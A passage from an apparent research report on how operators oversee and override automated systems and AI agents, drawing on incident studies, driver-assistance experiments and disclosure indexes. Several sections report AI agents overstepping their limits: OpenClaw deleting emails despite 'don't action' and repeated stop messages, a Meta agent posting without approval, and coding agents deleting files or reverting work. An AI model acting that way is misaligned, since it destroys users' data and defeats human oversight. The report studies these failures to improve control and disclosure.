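Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (March 2026) reported on a "trend of incidents" at the company's online retail business, citing a briefing note that listed changes made with generative AI among the factors. The retail business is a different part of Amazon, so the report does not settle the argument about AWS, but it suggests that managers saw a problem beyond one misconfigured role.

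### Agents run by someone else

Operators may also have to deal with an agent that belongs to another person or team. At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours sensitive company and user data was open to staff who were not authorized to see it, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

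The engineer knew about the agent but did not know it was about to post. The people responsible for the exposed data had even less reason to expect the post, since a colleague's use of an agent on a forum would not normally concern them.

Sometimes the agent belongs to another company. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon created product listings for independent retailers by copying information from their websites without their knowledge. Some listings had AI-generated pictures, or prices and stock levels that did not match the retailer's site. Retailers had to find out that a listing existed before they could correct it.

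The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit computer security group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). In the previous year, 82% said their organisations had discovered an agent they did not know about, and 41% said this had happened more than once. Unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation, and 40% pointed to subscription software with built-in automation. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

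In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of enterprises had discovered agents they had not known about. The Alliance wrote in its press release headline that 82% "have" unknown agents, but respondents could not report the ones they had yet to find. The Alliance also saw a contradiction between this finding and the 68% of respondents who were confident they could see their agents. At least half of the respondents must have both been confident and found a previously unknown agent. They may have been overconfident, as the Alliance suggests, or they may have become confident because their searches were finding agents.

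Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, though the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. People who answer an online survey about AI agents are probably more interested in the subject than their peers. The results are decent evidence that many security teams have found agents nobody told them about, but 82% is not a reliable estimate for companies in general.

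A smaller Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 respondents found that more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Its sponsor, Aembit, also had a commercial interest in the result. The finding is still plausible, because an agent that works through an employee's account can leave that employee's name in the logs, and someone tracing a problem would then suspect the employee first.

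### What 695 incidents can show

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns across a much larger set of failures. They began with 3,754 records from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which collect news reports of harm or controversy involving AI. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 in which the agent caused no failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695.

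Two of the researchers read 200 of these, chosen at random, and grouped the failures by what went wrong between person and agent. After more than 16 rounds of revision they had 12 categories, and an incident could belong to several. To test the categories, they each coded the same 139 incidents independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, which is good for judgements of this kind.

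They also recorded how much the agent did between points of human involvement. "Low autonomy" meant a person took part at each step, and "high autonomy" meant the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or watched.

| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role: people did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
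| Limited visibility: users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| No timely intervention: the failure was visible, but too late to prevent its effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person did not restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |

These counts can't be read as rates, because they depend on what journalists chose to cover and nobody knows how many times people used the same agents without trouble. The counts also leave out some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the records they had set aside and found that 23 should have qualified. If that share held for all 2,775 records set aside, they missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types is more reliable than the counts.

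Limited visibility is probably the most undercounted of the four, because newspapers can report an unseen action only after someone discovers it. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. The user found out because a folder of about 15 years of family photographs disappeared, but might not have noticed the loss of a less important folder, such as one of old invoices.

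The 88 cases of unclear role are less relevant to overrides than they sound, because most involved chatbots that misled the person talking to them, such as bots that claimed to be licensed therapists. A closer match to an operator's problem is a bot that answered questions on Reddit for about a week before anyone identified it. The site's users could not object to automation while they thought it was a person.

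In the 42 intervention failures, people had recognized the problem and tried to act on it. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot that managed network faults kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Stopping the bot would not have called back the technicians already on the road.

### Thirty breakdowns in coding agents

Incident databases rarely record what the user expected or which control they tried. Yan looked for these details in public problem reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A script ranked 1,161 reports by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation of control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan read 90 of the highest-ranked reports and 16 from an earlier search, and reconstructed 30 episodes.

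For each episode, Yan compared the limit the person was relying on with the one the software actually enforced.

| Gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing silently disabled the user's own checks for three days |
| Unseen capability: the person did not know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A background history feature woke a display 42 times in one night |
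| Soft instruction treated as hard: the person relied on a written request as if software enforced it | 5 | An agent asked to show old notes before deleting them deleted thousands of current ones |
| Broken hard control: the person understood the control correctly, and it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, but deleted a code branch anyway |

People were therefore mistaken about the agent or its controls in 27 of the 30 episodes, and making the existing controls more reliable would not have corrected those mistakes. The software may also restrict the agent more than the user thinks. Some Codex users had chosen full access and turned off approval requests, but a hidden setting for each task still blocked deletions they had explicitly authorized. With approval requests off, they had no way to approve a deletion when the agent needed it.

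No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began. People noticed during the action in nine episodes, after it but before further effects in five, and only after damage had occurred in 16. The absence of earlier detection is partly due to how Yan chose the cases. Each report had to involve an action or a change in the agent's control state with real consequences, which would generally exclude a user who cancelled a bad command in time. The later figures are more informative because the selection rules did not require that people notice the problem only after the damage was done.

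Intervention contained the problem fully in six episodes and partly in eight. It failed in eight, nobody attempted it in five, and the outcome was unknown in three. About a quarter of the 22 attempts with a known result succeeded completely. People who stopped an agent without difficulty had little reason to file a report, so these figures don't measure how often intervention works in everyday use.

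Yan was the only coder and did not carry out a plan to recode a fifth of the episodes as a check. An AI assistant proposed categories and drafted notes on the cases, but Yan made the final decisions and checked claims against the public record. Yan picked cases for how much they could reveal, and well-documented incidents were the most likely to be included. In 12 episodes, the only evidence for the explanation of the fault is the reporter's account. One of these is the schedule that ran 116 times, which Yan counted among the three broken controls. The final batch of 30 reports still contained new kinds of technical fault, so there are probably others that the study did not reach.

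### The rules that never loaded

In one of the 17 cases of unclear enforcement, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in subdirectories of a project, a feature described in the product's documentation. The user wrongly expected the rules to apply whenever the agent worked on files in those folders.

The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one reading tool. In auto mode, the product's instructions were to prefer shell commands for reading and writing. The agent followed them, so it never opened the files with that tool and edited them without the rules loaded.

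One of the agent's commands wrote a null byte, an invisible character, into a text file. The user's systems then committed the damaged file, copied it to other machines and backed it up. The user noticed only days later, when Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, began treating the file as binary data instead of text. Restoring the backup brought the corruption back, because the backup contained the damaged file.

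Each part of the software did what its designers intended. The user thought that rules in a folder apply to work in that folder, but they apply only if the agent opens a file with the right tool. Pilots using the altitude knob on the A320 similarly needed to know a hidden condition to predict what a familiar action would do. The pilots at least had a mode display that changed, whereas this user had no indication that the rules had not loaded.

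Loading the rules might not have prevented the damage, because a language model reads such rules as text and may not follow them, and a rule about safe editing might not have covered a stray character. But a message such as "no folder rules loaded" would have given the user a reason to check the file before it reached the backups. Yan recommends that when a user hands over work, the interface should show which part of the system enforces a limit, which actions the limit covers and what can bypass it.

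### What the agent does after "STOP"

A Gemini CLI user saw the agent making edits that nobody had requested and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, but then ran a Git command that restored earlier versions of files without checking whether the current ones contained unsaved work.

The user noticed the problem, traced it to the agent and sent a stop message that reached it in time. But the agent took the message as a reason to undo its work, using a command that could also erase the user's own work. Anyone who checked only for further edits would have concluded that the stop had succeeded.

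Pressing a stop button can erase an agent's work, though it may seem safer than typing a message, which the language model has to interpret. In *Stopping agent reverts changes*, a Cursor user complained that the button erased some pending changes and that it was unclear which ones were left. In *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, another user wanted to pause and inspect the work, but lost it. A reply on Cursor's forum called this "a real problem" and suggested saving small commits along the way.

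The Gemini user would probably have been glad if the agent had removed only the unrequested edits. The Cursor users wanted to keep what the agent had done. "Stop" can mean pause, do nothing further, or undo everything, and the agent's interface gave none of these users a way to say which they meant.

Other interventions addressed a symptom but not its cause. A Codex user stopped a stalled attempt to shorten a long conversation, but the next message started it again. Another pressed "Continue" after a safety block, and the logs recorded 15 identical terminations. In a third case, one part of the software reported an error after another part had already made the requested change, so retrying duplicated the work.

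Some users could not tell what state they would be restoring. After two restarts, one person found that a finished conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had returned with a "Continue" button. They did not press it because it might have repeated work with real effects. Yan recommends that after a stop, an agent separate completed actions from cancelled ones and show what resuming will repeat before it offers to continue. This information would have to come from the software that carries out the actions, since an agent's own account can be false or incomplete.

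### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can work in a person's email and other accounts. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages anyway.

The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation so that the language model can continue working with it. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait. She had been relying on a sentence in the conversation as if it were a permission setting, and she had no warning that it was gone.

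Yue saw on her phone what was happening. Her screenshots, which the software developer Simon Willison shared on a blog, show a message at 6:00 p.m. asking the agent what it was doing. She sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and a comment in its code read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

"I couldn't stop it from my phone," the Meta executive wrote in a post that drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted OpenClaw and end its processes there. Wang and colleagues report that she irreversibly lost more than 200 emails. However, OpenClaw wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and people can usually recover messages from the trash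 or an archive.

Yue lacked a control that worked from where she was. She knew the agent existed and could see it acting, so better visibility would not have saved the inbox. Shutting the agent down at the computer worked, but it kept deleting while she ran there.

Yue may have been able to stop the agent from her phone after all. PC Gamer found a reply telling her that OpenClaw would abort its task if she sent only the word "stop". She had used the word twice, but always in a longer message such as "STOP OPENCLAW". The reviewer found this odd enough to wonder whether the episode was real, but acknowledged that people panic. Yue called her trust in the agent a "rookie mistake". Even so, someone watching their inbox disappear is unlikely to guess that "stop" works only when sent by itself.

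OpenClaw's developers seem to have agreed. Version 2026.2.24-beta.1, released soon afterwards, added "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, to the phrases that end a task, along with "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still had to be the entire message, and the new list did not include "Stop don't do anything".

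## What should operators be told before they use a system?

OpenClaw would apparently have stopped if its user had sent the word "stop" by itself. She could have learned this from one line of instructions, but she would have had to read it beforehand and remember it while her inbox emptied. Some of the best evidence on whether such disclosure helps comes from experiments with drivers using *adaptive cruise control* (ACC). ACC holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Its sensors miss some hazards, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

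### Three descriptions of one system

Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 drivers use the same adaptive cruise control after reading one of three descriptions of it. Seventeen read a correct description, 17 read one that left out the system's problems, and 17 read one that added problems the system did not have. Everyone drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

The drivers also had a secondary visual task. Drivers who expect trouble should spend less time on it, so the researchers used it to measure how alert they were to situations the ACC might not handle. Beggiato (2014) describes the results in *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*.

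| Description | Trust in the ACC | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grew steadily | Drivers eased off the side task when a known problem was likely |
| Problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers eased off only after meeting the problem once |
| Problems added | Started lower, then grew | Drivers had become less alert to the imaginary problems by the second drive |

With use, all three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Drivers who had read the idealized description therefore learned what it left out, but only when the system failed unexpectedly. That may be acceptable when the first failure is mild, but the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 did not survive their first MCAS failure.

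Drivers also forgot correct information. In a second study, 15 drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove a real car with ACC ten times over two months. The limitations they never encountered on the road tended to drop out of their mental models. This is a problem for people who write manuals, because operators most need to have read about the rare failures. Beggiato recommended periodic reminders, perhaps on the car's display, and concluded that "the more information given, the better, in the long run".

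That conclusion rests mainly on measures of trust and acceptance. The side-task results show that informed drivers were more prepared for trouble, but not that they intervened sooner.

### Strong and weak mental models

*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) measured the interventions themselves. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, co-sponsored the study. The researchers asked 231 people four multiple-choice questions about adaptive cruise control (ACC). They recruited only from those who got at most one or at least three right, which gave them 39 drivers in a "weak" group and 39 in a "strong" one.

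To widen the gap in knowledge between the groups, the researchers then showed the strong group diagrams and detailed explanations of what the ACC could and could not do. The weak group saw short lists explaining how to turn it on, set the speed and turn it off. On a test afterwards, the strong group averaged 93% and the weak group 66%. Most of the difference came from questions about the system's limitations, on which the averages were 92% and 47%.

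Each driver then spent about 40 minutes in a simulator. The ACC did not detect three of the hazards: a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a vehicle drifting towards the edge of the lane. Among drivers who switched the ACC off, those in the strong group did so sooner, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). They also stayed further from the hazard (p = 0.04). The weak group had five collisions and the strong group had three, too few to compare.

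Drivers with higher test scores also tended to switch the ACC off faster, with correlations of −0.31 to −0.36 across the three hazards. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for only about 10 to 13% of the variation in how fast drivers switched it off. In another event, where the ACC did detect a slow vehicle and began to brake, the two groups switched it off about equally fast.

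The study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the information, because Gaspar and colleagues did not assign drivers to the groups at random, and 18 drivers in the strong group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) before, compared with three in the weak group.

Everyone knew that the ACC existed and had been taught how to turn it off, but the weak group knew less about its authority, and so about when they would need to act. They also misjudged how much they knew, since 36 of the 39 said that their knowledge of the system's functions and limitations had improved. Asking operators whether they feel well informed is therefore a bad way to check whether they are.

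In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) also found that drivers' mental models of ACC influenced how they reacted when it failed. Their trust in it had no effect. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), a follow-up to the 2020 study, observed new owners of cars with ACC. Six months of use improved their knowledge of ACC somewhat, and the combined data supported the link between mental models and performance.

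### Better knowledge, similar decisions

If good mental models help, training that improves them should lead to better interventions. Two 2025 studies tested versions of this idea, though neither exactly repeated the earlier experiments.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, taught 60 people about adaptive cruise control (ACC), a second system that keeps the car from drifting out of its lane, and a third that combines speed control with steering. Everyone learned what each system was for, how to switch it on and off, and where it would not work reliably. One group also answered practice questions and received feedback. Another also learned about driver-related risks, such as distraction and trusting the system too much.

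Drivers who received feedback learned the most. Their accuracy on questions about adaptive cruise control (ACC) rose from 62% to 91%, while the accuracy of those with only the basic training rose from 70% to 82%. All the drivers then faced situations in a simulator that the systems could not handle. Whichever training they had received, they made the right decision about 70% of the time and took about the same time to switch the system off, more than ten seconds on average. Only 43% responded correctly in a dark tunnel.

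In a second experiment, another 60 people either watched a video or sat in a real car, and either watched a demonstration or practised. Training in the car improved knowledge more than video did, but again no type of training led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the systems off.

Both experiments lacked an untrained group, so they do not show that training is useless. The basic course may have given drivers most of what they could use. With 15 to 20 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, feedback raised test scores substantially without visibly improving decisions.

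*Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared training with an owner's manual, a short illustrated summary on a tablet, and eight scenarios in a simulator. Each group had twelve people with no experience of the systems. Right after training, the summary group had improved by 18 percentage points more than the manual group on the multiple-choice questions. About a week later, the advantage was 14 points and no longer statistically significant.

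On a real road, the summary group switched the systems on about 1.4 times as often as the manual group. The researchers interpret this as safer engagement, which it might be if drivers were turning the systems off where they would not work and on again afterwards. The drivers might also have been more willing to use the systems. The study did not measure how quickly anyone intervened.

*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and colleagues, 2024) compared drivers who had learned about a system's limitations, drivers who had learned about their own responsibilities while using it, and drivers with no training. The drivers who had learned the limitations took over more slowly than either of the other groups, which is a concern for people who write long lists of warnings. Drivers who know a list of limitations may wait to see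 whether the situation is on it. Those who had learned their responsibilities also made fewer glances of three seconds or longer at a side task when nothing on the road suggested trouble.

Telling people about a system reliably changes what they believe about it. The effect on whether they act in time is smaller and less certain, and the wrong kind of information may make them slower to take over.

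### The case for telling operators less

Research on driver assistance systems supports giving operators a short manual. DeGuzman (2023) argues in a doctoral thesis that teaching drivers every limitation may be impractical because there are too many to learn and remember. In one of the thesis's surveys, knowledge of the limitations had no significant effect on how much experienced drivers trusted the systems or intended to rely on them. In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) found that people taught only their responsibilities did no worse on knowledge or intended reliance than people taught the limitations. Both kinds of training lowered trust in situations where the systems might not work.

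Drivers have little time to learn a new car's systems. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite an industry report that the whole handover at a dealership takes about 30 minutes. They also read manuals from 12 carmakers and found different names for the same function. One company's "Smart Cruise Control" was another's "Dynamic Radar Cruise Control". A driver who has studied one manual may not recognize the same system in another company's car.

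A procedure can also start from a symptom, so the operator does not need to know the cause. The runaway stabilizer checklist works this way, and Boeing defended the lack of detail in its manual partly for this reason.

Shortening a description means choosing what to emphasize, and that choice can affect how confident operators are in the system. Researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety gave participants one of two descriptions of the same system. Half read a description that called it "AutonoDrive" and emphasized its capabilities and convenience. The others read one that called it "DriveAssist" and emphasized its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both descriptions were accurate and included the important safety information. Singer and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, found that training that stressed a system's capabilities made drivers overconfident,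 even though the information was accurate.

The case for brevity is convincing for long lists of conditions in which a system may fail, but much weaker for basic facts such as which systems can act and how to stop them. The drivers in these experiments knew they were using the system and had a brake pedal under their foot. None of the experiments tested operators who did not know the automation was there.

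Drivers can also see the road, so even one who has learned only to keep watching can brake for a motorcycle without knowing whether the adaptive cruise control has detected it. Telling an office manager to keep watching an email agent achieves little if the agent runs on a distant server and the manager can't see what it is doing.

Someone has to know the system well to write a procedure that starts from a symptom, even if the operator does not. The runaway checklist worked because the cutout switches disconnected the electric trim, whichever function was driving it. A company that wants a rule such as "if strange emails go out, do this" has to know about every agent that can send email, or the rule may stop the wrong one.

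Operators need at least the basic facts, and those may not be enough. Gaspar and colleagues' weak group knew the ACC was there and how to turn it off, but still tended to act later. Operators probably also need to know the few limitations that are most dangerous and hardest to anticipate. For ACC, these might be its limitations with stationary vehicles and motorcycles, and the manual could cover the rest.

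### What developers of AI agents disclose

An employer can tell its staff what an agent is authorized to do only if it knows this itself, and it usually depends on the developer for that information. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) presented the first public database of such information and found that developers said plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety.

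*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the index, covers 30 prominent agents: chat assistants with tools, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each, or 1,350 in all, in public sources and correspondence with developers. The entries describe the agents as of 31 December 2025.

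No information was found for 227 of the fields. The gaps were worst in the part on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. In that part, 66% of the fields were empty for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants.

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a system's risks and how it tested them. Only four of the 30 agents had their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper gives the number as two.) Most of the others had only documents about the underlying language model, if any. An operator can't learn from a model's card which tools the agent has, what it remembers or when it asks for approval.

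Several of the findings bear directly on an override.

| What someone needs to know | What the Index found among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| What the agent has done | 10 gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning; 6 gave summarized reasoning without detailed traces of the tools used |
| How much it has been used | 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit |
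| How to stop it | 20 had a documented way to pause or stop; 4 acted autonomously and had none |
| Whether they are dealing with an AI | 21 had no documented practice of disclosing this by default |

The four systems with no documented way to stop them were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent or withdraw an agent from service. A manager may well hesitate to stop one agent if that means stopping all of the company's agents. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and receiving the result.

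Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had documented and did not run experiments on the agents, so a control missing from an agent's entry may still exist. A stop button might appear as soon as the agent starts work, for example, but a business deciding whether to adopt the agent could not plan around a button that nobody had described. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and developers of only four of the 30 agents replied with substantive comments.

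Some of the entries will already be out of date. The Index reports that command-line agents asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. But auto mode, now Claude Code's default on several plans, removes most of those requests. An annual survey can show what developers tend to leave out, but operators need current information about the specific agent they will use.

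### Who sees identifiers, logs and monitoring

Some information about agents has to come from their own activity. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed three measures in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024).

| Measure | What it does | Who would mainly see it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one | The websites, businesses and people the agent deals with |
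| Real-time monitoring | Checks the agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks problems | The organisation that runs the agent |
| Activity log | Keeps a record of what went into the agent and what it did | The organisation that runs the agent and, after an incident, investigators |

All three measures provide information to the website an agent visits or the organisation that runs it, so an operator can miss out on all of them. If a clerk's employer rents an agent from a software company, the company may have a complete log and an excellent monitoring system while the clerk sees only a finished invoice. The measures help with an override only if someone passes the information to the person who is supposed to intervene, quickly enough to be useful.

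Identifiers are most useful to people who come across someone else's agent. When an agent works through an employee's account, an identifier would show that the agent, not the employee, took an action. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested giving identifiers to individual instances of a system, such as one chat session, which would help when several copies are working at once.

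Few agents identify themselves reliably. According to Staufer and colleagues, seven of the 30 agents had published stable details that a website could use to recognize them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that the request came from that agent. The signature does not show the agent's user what it is doing on the website.

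Chan and colleagues also discuss the drawbacks of logging and monitoring. A full log of an email agent's work duplicates the user's correspondence, and whoever holds many such logs gains power over the people in them. People who run agents on their own computers may have no outside organisation to monitor them. The companies that supply their computing power or online tools could do some of the monitoring, but this would spread the private information further.

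### An authority record for a fictional email agent

The basic facts an operator needs could fit into an *authority record*, a document that states what an agent may do, when it acts, how to see it acting and how to stop it. An operator should not have to assemble these facts from a manual, a system card and a log. The example below is for Mailhand, a fictional agent that handles the shared inbox of a furniture repair shop and whose operator is the shop's office manager.

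| **Illustration: authority record for Mailhand** | |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A new message in the shared inbox. A schedule at 07:00 every weekday. A request from the manager. |
| Actions it may take without asking | Label and archive messages. Answer questions about opening hours. Send reminders about unpaid invoices. Set the out-of-office reply. |
| Actions that need approval | Sending any other email. |
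| Inherited access | Mailhand uses the manager's account. It can read all mail since 2019, the contacts and the shared calendar. Its emails go out under the manager's name. |
| Limits that software enforces | No more than 20 reminders a day. No permanent deletion. |
| Limits that are only written instructions | "Leave messages from the accountant alone." Mailhand may fail to follow this. |
| Signs that it is acting | An orange bar above the inbox on the office computer. A "Mailhand" label on everything it sends. The phone app shows the label but not the bar. |
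| Stop control | The Pause button on the computer or phone ends the current task within five seconds. Typing "stop" in the chat may not work. If Pause fails, remove Mailhand on the account's security page. |
| What continues after Pause | Emails in the outbox still go out two minutes after Mailhand writes them, unless someone deletes them. The out-of-office reply stays on. The 07:00 schedule runs again the next weekday unless someone turns it off. |
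| Last change | 3 March: daily limit on reminders raised from 5 to 20. |

Suppose the shop's list of payments is out of date. At 07:00 on a Monday, Mailhand starts sending reminders to customers who have already paid, writing four a minute. By 07:03 it has written 12, of which four have gone out and eight are in the outbox. If the manager only presses Pause, eight more customers will receive a wrong reminder, and the schedule will start again on Tuesday. The record includes instructions to empty the outbox and turn off the schedule as well.

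The record lists inherited access separately from permitted actions because the two can differ widely. Mailhand doesn't need to read mail from 2019, but it has access to it and could quote some of it in a reply. The record also puts the two kinds of limits in separate rows because people in several of Yan's coding incidents mistook one kind for the other.

The shop should not expect the manager to memorize the whole table, because evidence from drivers suggests that she will forget the lines about things that have never happened, such as what to do if Pause fails. The shop could put the triggers and the stop control beside the inbox, where she will see them, and have her practise a full stop every few months. Both suggestions are reasonable guesses from research on cars. The record's format is untested, and an experiment could compare managers who have the record with managers who have only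 the usual manual.

The shop and its software supplier would have to write the record together. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as joint products, where neither the platform provider nor the customer can see everything the other contributed. Mailhand's supplier knows what the Pause button does to the outbox, but only the shop knows that it connected the agent to the manager's own account and that customers' payments are on a list someone updates by hand.

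## Should an agent announce its interventions to the person expected to override it?

The repair shop's manager can learn from the authority record that Mailhand may send payment reminders at 07:00, but she needs an announcement to learn that eight wrong reminders are in the outbox this morning.

An announcement can show the operator that the agent caused a particular effect. *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion* (Spencer, 2000) describes a survey of 168 pilots of highly automated aircraft, more than 80% of whom had been surprised by the automation. Of the pilots who had been surprised, 39% never found out why the automation had behaved as it did, and 43% needed someone to explain it to them. The agent can also announce an intervention before it takes effect, which gives the operator more time to act.

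Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) showed in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* that pilots can miss changes in an autopilot's behaviour when the signs are poor. They designed an autopilot based on several real ones and modelled it with Petri nets, diagrams that track how a system moves between states, to find where it could change its behaviour without the pilot realizing. Ten pilots encountered three of these changes in a simulator.

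| What the autopilot did | Signs in the cockpit | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| Began to climb because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | The vertical speed turned red | Eight of the ten did not notice, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft |
| Disconnected because the aircraft was flying too fast | An overspeed alarm sounded and the autopilot indicator went out | All noticed, but three did not handle it correctly |
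| Levelled off instead of descending | Information on the main flight display | All noticed, but only one said he understood why |

The autopilot normally sounded an alarm when it disconnected, but in the second case it didn't, because the overspeed alarm had priority and the system could play only one alarm at a time. Designers who add announcements have to plan for such conflicts, since a single fault often sets off several warnings, as the false sensor reading did on the 737 MAX.

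The experiment used only ten pilots and an autopilot built for the purpose, so its results are weak evidence of how often pilots miss such changes in service. They do show that a colour change on a display can fail almost completely to alert pilots.

### What announcements cost

The announcements that people notice most reliably also tend to take the most attention away from whatever else they are doing. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of drawing a controller's attention to an aircraft on a large screen. Colour worked less well than movement, even when the colour was animated, and people sometimes missed the notification. They never missed a pulsating box around the aircraft, concentric circles, or a change in the opacity of the background. Of these, only the box drew attention without being too intrusive.

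An announcement may also lead operators to cancel an action they should have left alone. A pilot who hears that software is pushing the nose down might stop it during a real stall. The risk depends on how well the operator can judge the action in the time available, so it is highest when the operator knows little about the agent.

The best-known objection is that people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. They have good reason to, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful actions but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Over 10,000 actions, it will catch about ten harmful ones and raise about 200 false alarms. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right about 95% of the time.

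In aviation, one alarm often failed to prompt a correction. Spencer describes a NASA study of 500 reports to a US safety database, in which flying at the wrong altitude was the most common problem. In aircraft with electronic displays, air traffic controllers detected half the cases. The altitude alerter, an alarm meant to catch this mistake, prompted only 10% of the crews' recoveries. The alerter may work better than this suggests, because a pilot who heard it and levelled off in time would have had no deviation to report. The figure also does not show whether the other crews had learned to ignore the alarm, failed to hear it, or found the problem first.

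Announcements can make silence misleading, because an operator who is used to an agent announcing what it does will reasonably take silence to mean that it is doing nothing. If an autopilot disconnects and the alarm fails to sound, a pilot who relies on the alarm is worse off than one who never expected it and checks the display.

Grading warnings by likelihood can reduce false alarms without hiding uncertain events. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, describes "likelihood alarms", which indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. These helped busy people make better decisions about whether to interrupt their work than on/off alarms did.

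### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car shows what can happen when designers worry about false alarms but still rely on a person to intervene. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

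The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
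| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision with a bicycle, too late to steer around it, and began a one-second suppression of braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
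| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer left |

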